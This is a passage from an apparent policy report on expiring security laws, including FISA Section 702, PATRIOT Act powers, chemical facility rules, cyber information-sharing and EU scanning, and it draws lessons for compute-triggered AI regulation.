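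The evidence is limited, though, because the appeals court ruled at almost the same time. Even without a deadline, the ruling might have ended bulk collection, or Congress might have acted on it later. The safest conclusion is that the expiry date started to matter once people outside the government knew what was up for renewal.

### Powers that never had a deadline

Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act let investigators search a home or business in secret and tell the owner afterwards. It applied to any criminal investigation, not just terrorism cases. Fox News pointed out before the Act's first sunset deadline that Section 213 had no expiry date.

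Congress also narrowed Section 213, although it had no expiry date. The 2001 text allowed investigators to delay notice of a search for a "reasonable period". The 2006 renewal law replaced this with a limit of 30 days, which judges could extend by 90 days at a time. The House had wanted 180 days and the Senate seven. The law also removed the risk of delaying a trial as a reason for secrecy and required judges to report on the warrants. The expiry dates on other powers had led to the bill that made these changes, so it would be misleading to count Section 213 simply as a permanent power that was narrowed without a deadline.

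National security letters also had no expiry date in the PATRIOT Act, and the 2006 law let recipients challenge them in court. Federal judges had already found constitutional problems with the letters, so Congress had a reason to act apart from the deadline. The same law made it a crime to knowingly break a letter's gag order, with up to five years in prison for anyone who did so to obstruct an investigation.

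The NSA's bulk collection of internet records is a closer comparison with the phone program. From July 2004, the NSA collected these records under a part of FISA that Section 214 of the PATRIOT Act had extended to the internet. Section 214 was one of the fourteen sections that Congress made permanent in 2006, so the law behind the program no longer had an expiration date. But after several years and serious violations of the court's rules, the NSA decided that the program had limited value and stopped asking the court to renew it. The internet program had ended by January 2014, while the phone program, which depended on an expiring law, was still running.

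### The lapse of 2020

The NSA stopped using its new phone records power before Congress had to decide whether to keep it. In June 2018, the agency announced that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, and that it was deleting three years of records. It suspended the program in August 2019.

On March 11, 2020, four days before the deadline, the House passed a bill that would have formally ended the phone records power, renewed the others, and stopped the FBI from using Section 215 to get cell phone location data. According to EFF (2020), Senator Mitch McConnell knew that trying to take up this bill without debating amendments would fail, so he proposed a 77-day extension with no changes. The Senate passed the extension, but the House left town without voting on it.

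In earlier disputes, Congress had often passed short extensions while it argued about reforms, according to *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020). In 2020, however, the powers expired on March 15. Two days later, in the Senate speech *FISA*, Thune (2020) still listed renewing them as one of the chamber's three priorities for the week, along with the coronavirus response.

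In May the Senate passed an amended version of the House bill by 80 votes to 16, according to JD Supra's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* (2020). It would have kept the powers until December 2023. The House asked for negotiations on June 1, and the bill went no further. Both chambers had voted to renew the powers with new limits, but the powers lapsed because the chambers couldn't agree on a text. Madison had feared something similar in 1790, that a law could lapse even though most legislators wanted to keep it.

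The three powers were still expired in April 2026, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities*. In most new investigations, the FBI can again seek FISA orders for records from only the four kinds of business on the pre-2001 list. But the expired powers still apply to investigations that began before the deadline and to offenses that began or took place before it, because each expiry clause makes an exception for them.

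The FISA court issued six business records orders in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025, and ODNI identified none of them as issued under the restored pre-2001 rules. The three orders in 2025 produced about 268,000 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers, up from about 5,400 in 2023. Many would have belonged to people who had only been in contact with a target. The government can evidently still collect a lot of information under a power several years after it expires.

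In an October 2020 letter to two senators, the Department of Justice (2020) said the lapse had created "critical gaps" in its investigative options. The FBI could sometimes use grand jury subpoenas, national security letters or ordinary court orders instead, but some investigations of foreigners involved no crime, which ruled out criminal tools. The department also said the FBI had not used the president's own powers to do what the expired law had allowed. The department wanted Congress to restore the law, and its letter gave no example of an investigation that had suffered, so it is hard to tell how serious the gaps were.

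The exception for older investigations has no end date, whereas court orders under Section 702, which lapsed in June 2026, can last at most a year after they are issued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). A compute law with an open-ended exception might keep its safety duties in force for every model trained before the expiry date. Developers would then have to follow two sets of rules, and a new model could be exempt from duties that still applied to an older, weaker one.

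## FISA Section 702, from its renewals to its lapse in 2026

The government used Section 702 far more than the PATRIOT Act's lone wolf power, and leading members of both parties called Section 702 essential. Congress still let it lapse on June 12, 2026. Surveillance under it has continued because the FISA court had approved another year of it in March.

### What the government can collect

For an ordinary foreign intelligence wiretap, the government must show the FISA court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 dropped that requirement for foreigners outside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets,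 protect information about Americans and search what they collect. The court either approves the certification for up to a year or orders the government to fix it. Agencies can then pick targets without going back to the court, and they can direct American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025. According to the House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), information from Section 702 contributes to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

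The controversy is mostly about Americans. Suppose a student in Ohio emails a cousin in Istanbul whom the NSA has targeted. The agencies can't target the student, but the emails go into their database. An FBI agent can search the database for the student's address and read the emails without a warrant. Privacy advocates in both parties want a judge to approve these searches first. Intelligence officials reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, and that a second approval would hinder investigations into terrorism and spying.

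### A six-month law that lasted

Section 702 grew out of a temporary law. The Bush administration had secretly intercepted international calls and emails without going through the FISA court, whose procedures it considered too burdensome. After the press revealed the program in 2005, the administration asked for the court's approval. In January 2007 the court let the government decide for itself whether there was probable cause to link someone to Al Qaeda. When the order came up for renewal in May, the court took back the power to decide this and required the government to seek approval for each target. The administration told Congress that this requirement used considerable resources and left an "intelligence gap".

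Congress responded in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, which was to last 180 days. It let the attorney general authorize surveillance of people abroad for up to a year. The court could reject the government's procedures for avoiding purely domestic communications only if the government had made a clear error.

The Act expired in February 2008, and Congress didn't pass a replacement until July. The new law, which created Section 702, gave the court a fuller review of the government's procedures. It also required the government to get individual court orders to target Americans abroad. Congress thus tightened the temporary law somewhat, but also turned a six-month power into one that lasted almost eighteen years. This is close to Berman's worry that a short term makes a strong power easier to enact.

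### Renewals in 2012, 2018 and 2024

In 2012 Congress changed only Section 702's expiry date, moving it to the end of 2017. President Trump signed a six-year renewal in 2018, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The renewal limited the FBI's searches and required the government to adopt search procedures that met constitutional standards.

The 2018 law also generally banned "abouts" collection, in which the government collects messages that mention a target but are not to or from one. The government could resume it with the court's approval after giving congressional committees 30 days to review the plan. In an emergency, it didn't have to wait. Some observers thought this left Americans' private messages at risk, because the government could restart the collection without another vote.

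The next deadline was December 31, 2023. Congress used the annual defense bill to move it to April 19, 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024). On April 12, the House passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act 273 to 147 (Tech Policy Press, *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*). The Senate passed it 60 to 34 (Cases of Note, *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act passes House*, 2024).

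The House had rejected an amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans in a 212 to 212 tie, Connecticut Public (2026) reports.

Members who wanted limits got several smaller ones instead. An FBI supervisor or lawyer now had to approve most searches about Americans, and the bureau's deputy director had to approve searches about politicians and journalists. The law barred searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with some exceptions. It also banned abouts collection completely.

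The same law widened surveillance. It let agencies collect information on the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths, and search the database to vet any foreigner seeking to travel to the United States. It also expanded the list of businesses that must help with surveillance.

FBI searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law can't account for all of the fall, since it partly codified approval procedures the FBI already had.

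| Deadline | New expiry date | What widened | What narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 2008 (Protect America Act) | None; Section 702 replaced it in July 2008 | Nothing during the lapse | Fuller court review under the replacement |
| Dec. 31, 2012 | Dec. 31, 2017 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dec. 31, 2017 | Dec. 31, 2023, after a short extension | A legal route for resuming abouts collection | FBI searches; abouts collection in most cases |
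| Dec. 31, 2023 | Apr. 19, 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Apr. 19, 2024 | Apr. 20, 2026 | Businesses that must help; drug intelligence; vetting of travelers | Approval rules for FBI searches; full ban on abouts collection |
| Apr. 20, 2026 | Apr. 30, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Apr. 30, 2026 | June 12, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |
| June 12, 2026 | Not renewed as of Dec. 7, 2026 | Nothing | No new yearly approvals; existing orders run out by March 2027 |

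Restore the Fourth, a group that opposes warrantless surveillance, argues in *Letting FISA 702 Lapse Will Not "Place Our National Security In Peril"* that officials use each deadline to rush Congress into renewing the law without reforms. That describes 2012 well, but the 2018 and 2024 renewals both added limits. The Congressional Research Service observes that Congress has made most of its changes to Section 702 in renewal bills, so Congress has both narrowed and expanded the surveillance powers at deadlines.

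### How data centers came under the law

Before 2024, the government could direct phone companies, email services and cloud computing services to help with Section 702 surveillance. It could also direct any other communication provider with access to communications in transit or in storage.

In 2022 the FISA court sided with an unnamed company that had refused to help. The details are secret, but people who spoke to reporters said the case involved a data center, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*. The judges reportedly found that a data center didn't fit the definition because it doesn't itself let its customers send or receive messages. The government lost again on appeal.

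The House Intelligence Committee tried to reverse these rulings by rewriting the catch-all. Its first draft covered any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to carry or store communications, even if the provider did not itself deal in communications. ZwillGen warned that this could include commercial landlords, shared workspaces and hotels, and perhaps companies that clean the rooms where the equipment is kept. The firm's Marc Zwillinger had taken part in the secret case as an outside adviser to the court.

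Congress passed a revised version that exempted hotels and similar places, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Zwillinger told The Washington Times (2024) that it still covered data centers and commercial landlords. But the Senate Intelligence Committee called the change a "technical modification" to keep up with communications technology in the Congressional Record (2024).

The Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group that favors tighter limits on surveillance, thinks the government made the wording broad because naming data centers would have revealed what the secret case was about. If so, members of Congress voted for a broad expansion partly because the government wouldn't let them write a narrow one in public. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP provision narrowed but remains classified* describes a later proposal to limit the change to the type of provider in a classified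 court opinion, which would have left the public with no way to know who was covered.

The government could order many more businesses to help it collect the same kinds of communications as before. A renewal bill could expand a compute rule in the same way. Suppose the old law applied to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the new one applied to any company with access to equipment that may be used for such training. The rule would reach data center owners and perhaps their landlords, even though the compute threshold hadn't changed.

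The government wanted a new definition because it had lost in court, and the deadline gave it a bill that most members felt they had to pass. In 2026 Representative Andy Biggs and several other Republicans tried to use a renewal bill to undo the change. Their amendment, listed in the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 8035*, would have ended the expanded definition on December 31, 2026. Legislators can therefore put an expiry date on one addition to a law without making the whole law expire.

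### The failed renewals of 2026

Earlier renewals had each lasted more than five years, but the 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two. A few months before the new deadline, Marquis (2025) suggested in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* that Congress might pass a clean extension because the 2024 reforms had succeeded. Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, came to support a clean extension for that reason. He had voted for the warrant amendment and against the 2024 law, but in 2026 he said the law's reforms had "made a huge difference". President Trump wanted a clean extension of 18 months.

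The House rejected two proposals within an hour on the morning of April 17, three days before the deadline. The first, a five-year renewal with heavier penalties for abuse and a section on warrants, lost 200 to 220 at 1:22 a.m., according to the Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat* (2026). Jim McGovern, a Democrat, pointed out that the section on warrants only repeated what the FBI could already do. It would not have stopped agents from searching the database without a warrant. Some Republicans voted no because the reforms were too weak, and others because they wanted none.

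The clean 18-month extension then failed 197 to 228, with 20 Republicans voting against it. The House finally passed a ten-day extension, and the Senate approved it by voice vote that morning, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026).

As with the PATRIOT Act in 2006, members could reject a bill they disliked and expect a short extension instead of a lapse. Chip Roy, a Republican who wanted stronger reforms, had been asking House leaders for such an extension.

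On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191. Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) reported that 42 Democrats voted for it and 22 Republicans against. The bill did not require warrants for the FBI's searches about Americans, but a lawyer would have had to approve them, and agents would have had to justify each one in writing to the intelligence director's office. Anyone who intentionally misused the program could have gone to prison for up to five years. The bill would also have required the attorney general to issue new rules ensuring that certain members of Congress and their staff could attend the FISA court's proceedings, according to the text on congress.wiki (2026).

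The Senate refused to take up the House bill. Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) describes the bill as dead on arrival because Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency. No such currency existed, and the ban was unrelated to surveillance. Supporters of a ban had hoped the deadline would get it passed, but it helped defeat the renewal.

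The Senate sent back a 45-day extension, which the House passed by 261 to 111 on April 30. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the program, objected at first. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he let the extension pass after the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised to ask the administration to declassify the FISA court's March ruling. In early December the government had still not published the ruling.

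By early June, members seemed to be moving toward a three-year renewal with moderate reforms. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) says that even the Democrats closest to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was the choice, because they feared he would use information from the program against Trump's opponents.

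A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11 the House rejected a clean three-week extension by 198 to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) counted seven Democrats in favor and 19 Republicans against. Trump named a permanent nominee, Jay Clayton, a few hours later, but the House had already left for recess. Section 702 lapsed at the end of June 12.

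Privacy-minded Republicans had opposed clean extensions all year, but the bill lost its usual Democratic supporters because of the dispute over Pulte. Most of them still supported the surveillance itself but were unwilling to give it to an official they didn't trust, and the deadline let them act on that objection. If the law had been permanent, they would have needed a new bill to restrict what Pulte could do, and Trump could have vetoed it.

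### Why surveillance continued

A transition clause in the 2008 law keeps any order, authorization or directive in force until its own expiration date, even if Section 702 has ended. Congress updated this clause when it passed the ten-day extension, according to the bill's text on Bill Sponsor. The Brennan Center reports that the FISA court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026. The government can therefore keep collecting until March 17, 2027, a little over nine months after the lapse.

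Some members of Congress were less sure. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said no court had tested this theory and that it would be wrong to "roll the dice". Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chair, thought companies might stop helping because they would lose their protection against lawsuits.

The law is clearer than they suggested. The Congressional Research Service explains that the transition clause also preserves the companies' protection from liability, and that the government can still ask the FISA court to enforce its directives. The court faced a very similar question after the Protect America Act expired in 2008, when Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under it, and ruled that the directive was still in effect. That case involved an earlier law with slightly different wording, so a company could try again, but its argument would be weak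 and it would risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

Glenn Gerstell, a former top lawyer at the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that accepting even a small risk was irresponsible when Congress could easily have avoided it. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center thought the risk was limited and wanted Congress to use the time to add protections for Americans.

The lapse would matter much more after March 17, 2027. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Preparing about 350,000 applications would be impractical. Many targets would also not meet that standard, because a foreigner can have useful information without working for a foreign power.

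The president might try to fill part of the gap without Congress. On June 6, before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies list the targets they might lose, look for other ways to reach them and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing the surveillance. The reversion point for Section 702 may therefore depend on what powers the president claims as well as on the older law. Members of Congress who let a power lapse to limit it could end up with a substitute they had no part in writing.

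### The push to renew before January

In November, the Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress, which takes office in January 2027. Some supporters of Section 702, including Democrats, therefore wanted to renew it before then. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing for a vote in the lame-duck session. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, said that if Congress waited until early 2027, it would pass "a very different 702". Wyden agreed that the chances of reform had improved and said he had never felt so close to it.

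Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Politico that the plan was again to attach the renewal to the defense bill, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress, warning that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. More than 25 civil society groups joined EFF in opposing any attempt to add the renewal to the bill at the last stage, when members would have little chance to debate or amend it.

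One House bill would restore Section 702 unchanged. A Senate bill would add a warrant requirement and narrow the definition of companies that must help. Congress could make either version permanent or give it another expiry date.

By December 7, Congress had still not renewed the law. Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026) reported that day that dozens of House members from both parties were asking their leaders for a separate vote, so that Congress could consider privacy reforms first.

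### How running orders change the bargaining

Congress often renews expiring security powers, but it let surveillance powers lapse in 2008, 2020 and 2026. In 2008 it passed a replacement after five months. In 2020 and again in April 2026, both chambers wanted a renewal but couldn't agree on a text. The lapses mostly resulted from disagreement over terms rather than a decision to end the powers.

The transition clause also made this lapse easier to accept. The table shows how many months of surveillance the government would lose under lapses of different lengths, assuming all its existing orders end on the same day.

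| Length of the lapse | If orders end with the law | If orders run nine more months | If orders run twelve more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month lost | None | None |
| 5 months, as in 2008 | 5 months lost | None | None |
| 12 months | 12 months lost | 3 months lost | None |
| 24 months | 24 months lost | 15 months lost | 12 months lost |

Because existing orders had nine months left, members who voted no in June could expect surveillance to continue. This weakened the usual argument for a clean extension, that any gap would be dangerous. It also weakened the reformers' position, because they couldn't offer to restore surveillance that hadn't stopped. Six months later, Congress had neither renewed Section 702 nor added a warrant requirement.

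Both sides' threats will become more serious as March 17 approaches, but a different Congress will be deciding by then, because the transition clause moved the real deadline into the next Congress. Himes's hurry in November makes more sense as a response to the election than to the danger of losing intelligence, since the existing orders still had four months to run.

If surveillance had been about to stop the night after the House's June 11 vote, some Democrats might have accepted three more weeks despite Pulte, though it is hard to know how the vote would have gone. The 2026 lapse is therefore fairly good evidence about expiring laws that let existing orders continue, but weaker evidence about laws that end everything at once.

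The government may also be able to time its orders to outlast a deadline. In 2024 the FISA court reportedly approved another year of surveillance on April 5, two weeks before Section 702 was due to expire. In 2026 it did so about five weeks before the original April deadline. These may just have been the usual dates for a yearly approval, but they meant that surveillance would not have had to stop immediately at either deadline.

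A regulator could do the same with a compute rule. Suppose thirty developers need yearly approval for their safety plans, and approved plans stay in force for their full year even if the law lapses. If the regulator spreads the approvals evenly over the year, two or three plans would expire each month after a lapse. If it approves all thirty in the last month before the deadline, none would expire for at least eleven months. Companies that wanted a higher threshold would then gain little by blocking the renewal.

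Legislators could prevent this by ending every approval no later than, say, 90 days after the law expires. That would protect developers and the regulator somewhat from an accidental lapse, while a long dispute would still affect both. But 90 days would have covered only part of the five-month gap in 2008. A shorter limit makes the deadline more effective but also makes it more likely that the safety duties will stop.

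## What happens when a safety or security rule expires

Federal anti-terrorism rules for American chemical plants expired overnight in July 2023, with no 90-day buffer, two days after the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them. Congress had not restored them by September 2026. They are the closest precedent for the lapse of a compute-triggered rule, because their coverage also depended on a measured quantity.

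### A rule triggered by quantity

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards were meant to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them near people. A company had to report to what is now the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) if it held, or planned to hold, more than a threshold quantity of any of over 300 listed chemicals. CISA then decided which sites were high-risk, based mainly on the quantity and concentration of the chemicals they held. In 2023 it classed about 3,200 of some 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

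Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards for things such as fences, staff background checks and cybersecurity. The company could choose its own measures, but CISA inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections.

Heim and Koessler want a similar two-step system for AI, with compute as the first filter. The chemical rules show that a government can run such a system for years, but also that it can miss some sites. In 2014, GAO compared state records with reports from companies holding ammonium nitrate, an explosive fertilizer, and found more sites in the state records, as Anderson (2019) told a Senate committee. Some of those sites didn't have to report, but others may have broken the law. A regulator could similarly check AI developers' reports against cloud companies' billing records.

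The number of high-risk sites fell from 4,011 in 2014 (Insurance Journal, 2014) by about 800 by the time the rules ended. If a compute rule's coverage grew over time, legislators would have a reason to trim it that Congress did not have here.

### Seventeen years of extensions

Congress authorized the rules in a 2006 spending law with an expiry date. For several years it extended them for short periods while members argued about a longer-term law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security*, some members wanted to keep the rules as they were, others wanted to rewrite them, and many doubted that the Department of Homeland Security was running them well.

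By July 2014, the expiry date was October 4 of that year. *Statutory Authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (Shea, 2014) compares the old law with its proposed replacement. A report commissioned by Senator Tom Coburn and released in July 2014 called the rules "a broken program" and said that many of the riskiest sites were "effectively unregulated". Later that year, Congress passed a new law that extended and changed the program. This is roughly what Gersen's learning argument predicts legislators will do when they have evidence of failure and a deadline.

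Congress did less at later deadlines. One extension of the chemical facility rules lasted only 15 months, which a House supporter defended as time to work on a long-term law (speech on Vote Smart). As of February 2020, the rules were due to expire that April, according to the research service's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2020). Congress extended them again, to July 27, 2023.

*CFATS and Congress* (2023), from the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, points out that neither the Congress of 2021–22 nor the next one held an oversight hearing on the program before it lapsed. A sunset clause is supposed to prompt that kind of review, but here the deadline prompted a bill, which the House received on July 6, three weeks before the rules expired.

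### One senator's objection

The House passed its two-year extension on July 25. The next day Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican, objected. The exchange interrupted a debate on the defense bill, so it appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

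Paul told the Senate that he was "actually for it" and thought the country should have terrorism standards. But he called the program costly, said it kept small companies out of the business, and complained that no committee had checked whether it worked. He offered to let the extension pass if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would have required checking each new bill for overlap with existing programs. Peters had helped move that act through committee, but he refused, saying that other committees still had concerns about it. Paul then objected to the extension. The senators left for their summer recess, and the rules expired.

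Paul's complaint about duplication had some basis, but the evidence of overlap was weak for most sites. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021) had found eight federal programs whose requirements or guidance matched at least half of the 18 standards, but it counted only about 550 of the 3,300 regulated sites, or 16 percent, as definitely subject to other programs.

The rules lapsed even though companies they regulated wanted them extended. Peters listed Dow, BASF, the US Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations as supporters of a five-year extension. A compute rule that most developers only tolerate could lapse at least as easily.

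The choice of date also mattered. The House bill originally moved the expiry to September 30, 2025, the end of the government's financial year, when Congress has to pass funding bills. Members could then have extended the program again by adding a line to one of those bills. A committee changed the date to July 27, 2025. A late-July deadline gives a program its own vote, but it comes just before the recess, when there may be time only for unanimous consent. A compute rule with a September deadline would be harder for a single objector to block, but Congress would also be more likely to extend it unchanged without examining it.

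### What the government stopped doing

CISA suspended enforcement at once. Sites no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, according to *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023). CISA estimated that it was missing 160 inspections a month and 9,000 checks of names against the terrorist watchlist, according to *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2023). At that rate, it would have missed about 6,000 inspections by September 2026.

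Paul had predicted that "nobody will notice". In Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*, he said that companies had 20 years to secure their sites and would not tear down their fences. He was probably right about the fences, but sites also need people to watch the cameras and respond to alarms, and the Congressional Research Service noted that owners could now stop paying for that. CISA officials told GAO that inspectors had found improperly labeled chemicals, missing background checks, and intrusion alarms that were incomplete or unmonitored.

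Companies also can't replace the watchlist checks, because only the government can search the list. CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people when the rules expired. Over the life of the program, it found 13 people who were on the list. The program cost the government about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match. It's unclear whether this was good value, because nobody knows what those 13 people would have done, and being on the list doesn't prove that someone is planning an attack.

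Before the program lapsed, Mark Green, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked GAO to study what would happen if it ended. "I guess we'll find out this way," he told Bloomberg Government. Almost three years later, CISA still had not assessed the effects. GAO considered analyzing the old inspection and enforcement records but found them too unreliable to use because CISA no longer maintained them properly. The lapse also ended the collection of new data, so it is now very hard to compare security before and after the lapse.

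The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. Six chemical companies and three trade associations told GAO that losing the watchlist checks was their biggest security problem since the lapse. GAO cautions that these interviews don't represent the whole industry, and the companies had reasons to like the program. Four months after the lapse, CISA's Murray wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory chemical security program for the first time in 15 years, which doesn't show whether the danger had increased.

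The staff figures do not clearly support the argument that expiry dates drive experts away. At the end of September 2024, fourteen months after the lapse, CISA still had 214 people working on chemical security, with 96 percent of its positions filled. A year later it had 52. The fall followed the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, which also affected agencies whose laws had not expired. Still, a legal duty to inspect 3,200 sites might have made some of those jobs harder to cut.

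CISA had moved its inspectors to ChemLock, a voluntary program that offers companies free security advice. In 2025 it stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. One company told GAO that when an illegal campfire spread to its perimeter fence, its CISA contact coordinated the response with police, firefighters and the railroad next door. The company said it would not have known whom to call without that contact. Voluntary help had partly replaced the expired rules for about two years, but the law did not require CISA to keep providing it at that level.

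GAO recommended in 2026 that CISA find a way for companies to voluntarily have their staff checked. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation in August, citing privacy, legal problems and cost. It also said it could no longer require companies to report, accept inspections or carry out security plans.

### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and other legal trouble when they share what they know about hackers. It doesn't require them to share. When the Act lapses, a company can still share, but its lawyers may tell it not to.

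The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, when Congress failed to pass the stopgap funding bill that would have extended it. Congress revived it that November and has since kept it going with short extensions. The latest moved the expiry date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). President Trump signed the stopgap bill containing that extension on September 2. The bill also extended the Environmental Protection Agency's power to charge fees under a chemicals law (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*), but members of Congress voting on it were mainly deciding whether to keep the government open.

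It is unclear whether companies shared less threat data during the lapse, because much of this sharing is private and a decision not to send a warning leaves little trace. The repeated deadlines may also have discouraged companies from building systems to share this data, since the legal protection they would rely on might last only a few months.

### The EU's permission to scan messages

A temporary exemption from EU privacy law let online platforms voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. In 2024, lawmakers extended the exemption to April 2026 while they negotiated a permanent law, but they didn't finish in time. The member states' governments wanted to extend the exemption again, but the European Parliament refused to let scanning continue without review by a judge, and the exemption lapsed.

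In June the governments tried to revive the exemption, and Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) warned that this could backfire. On July 9 the Parliament backed a narrower version (European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026). It had accepted that court review would be hard to impose and now asked only that encrypted messages be excluded (Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*). The governments agreed on July 23. The revived exemption leaves out encrypted messaging services (CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026) and runs until April 8, 2028 (Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks for child sexual abuse*).

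Members of the Parliament had bargaining power because they were willing to let the exemption lapse. They got a limit, though not the one they had first demanded. The limit may have changed practice less than its wording would lead a reader to expect, because end-to-end encryption already stops a platform from reading messages on its own servers.

During the gap of about three and a half months, platforms had to either stop scanning or continue without the exemption's protection. It is unclear how much scanning stopped.

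### Comparing the lapses

| | Chemical standards | Cyber information-sharing law | EU scanning exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did most legislators want it gone? | No. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it | No. Congress has repeatedly extended it | No. The Parliament wanted limits on it |
| What blocked renewal? | One senator, who wanted an unrelated bill passed | A failed funding bill that included the extension | The Parliament, which wanted court review |
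| Did conduct change? | Inspections and watchlist checks stopped; the effect on site security is unknown | Unclear | Unclear |
| How did it return? | It had not returned by September 2026 | On short extensions | Narrower, without encrypted messages |

None of these laws expired because a majority had examined it and found it useless. Only the EU exemption came back narrower. The members who blocked its renewal objected to the exemption itself and wanted a specific change. Paul wanted something other than a change to the chemical rules, so they would have continued as they were even if he had won.

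The Section 702 lapse doesn't show whether Congress would have made a deal if surveillance had stopped at once. The chemical rules did stop at once, and Congress still didn't make a deal. An immediate stop seems to pressure legislators only if they expect to see harm soon and be blamed for it. With rare dangers such as terrorism at chemical plants or an AI disaster, they may expect neither.

### A missing year of compute reports

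If a compute reporting duty lapsed, the government would mainly lose information, and there would probably be little immediate harm. The largest developers would keep testing their models for their own reasons, and they would still have duties under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

Suppose the imaginary reporting law lapses on December 31, 2030, and Congress revives it a year later. The regulator counted thirty companies above 10^26 FLOP in 2030 and counts forty-five in 2032. It doesn't know whether the fifteen new ones crossed the threshold gradually or all at once after chip prices fell. It may never hear about a company that trained one large model in 2031 and then gave up. If training compute kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest models would have grown from, say, 10^28 to 4 × 10^28 FLOP during the lapse.

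Legislators who want to raise the threshold would most need the information lost during a lapse, because their best evidence is a count showing how far the rule's coverage has grown. Losing that information would weaken the case for narrowing the rule at the next vote. It would also be harder to learn whether the rule had changed anything, since the regulator would have no record of how developers behaved while it was not in force.

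Part of a compute record can be rebuilt after a lapse, though, unlike a missed inspection. Developers know how much computation they used, and cloud companies have billing records. Congress could require reports covering the lapse when it revived the law, if the companies had kept their records. Safety test results are harder to recover, because a developer can't report on a test it never ran, and testing an old model in 2032 wouldn't show what the developer knew at release.

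Legislators could prepare for a lapse by including two small duties that outlast the rest of the law. Developers would keep their training and testing records for a few years after the lapse, and the regulator would keep the reports it already had in a form that auditors could use. Neither duty would extend the regulator's power to demand new reports.

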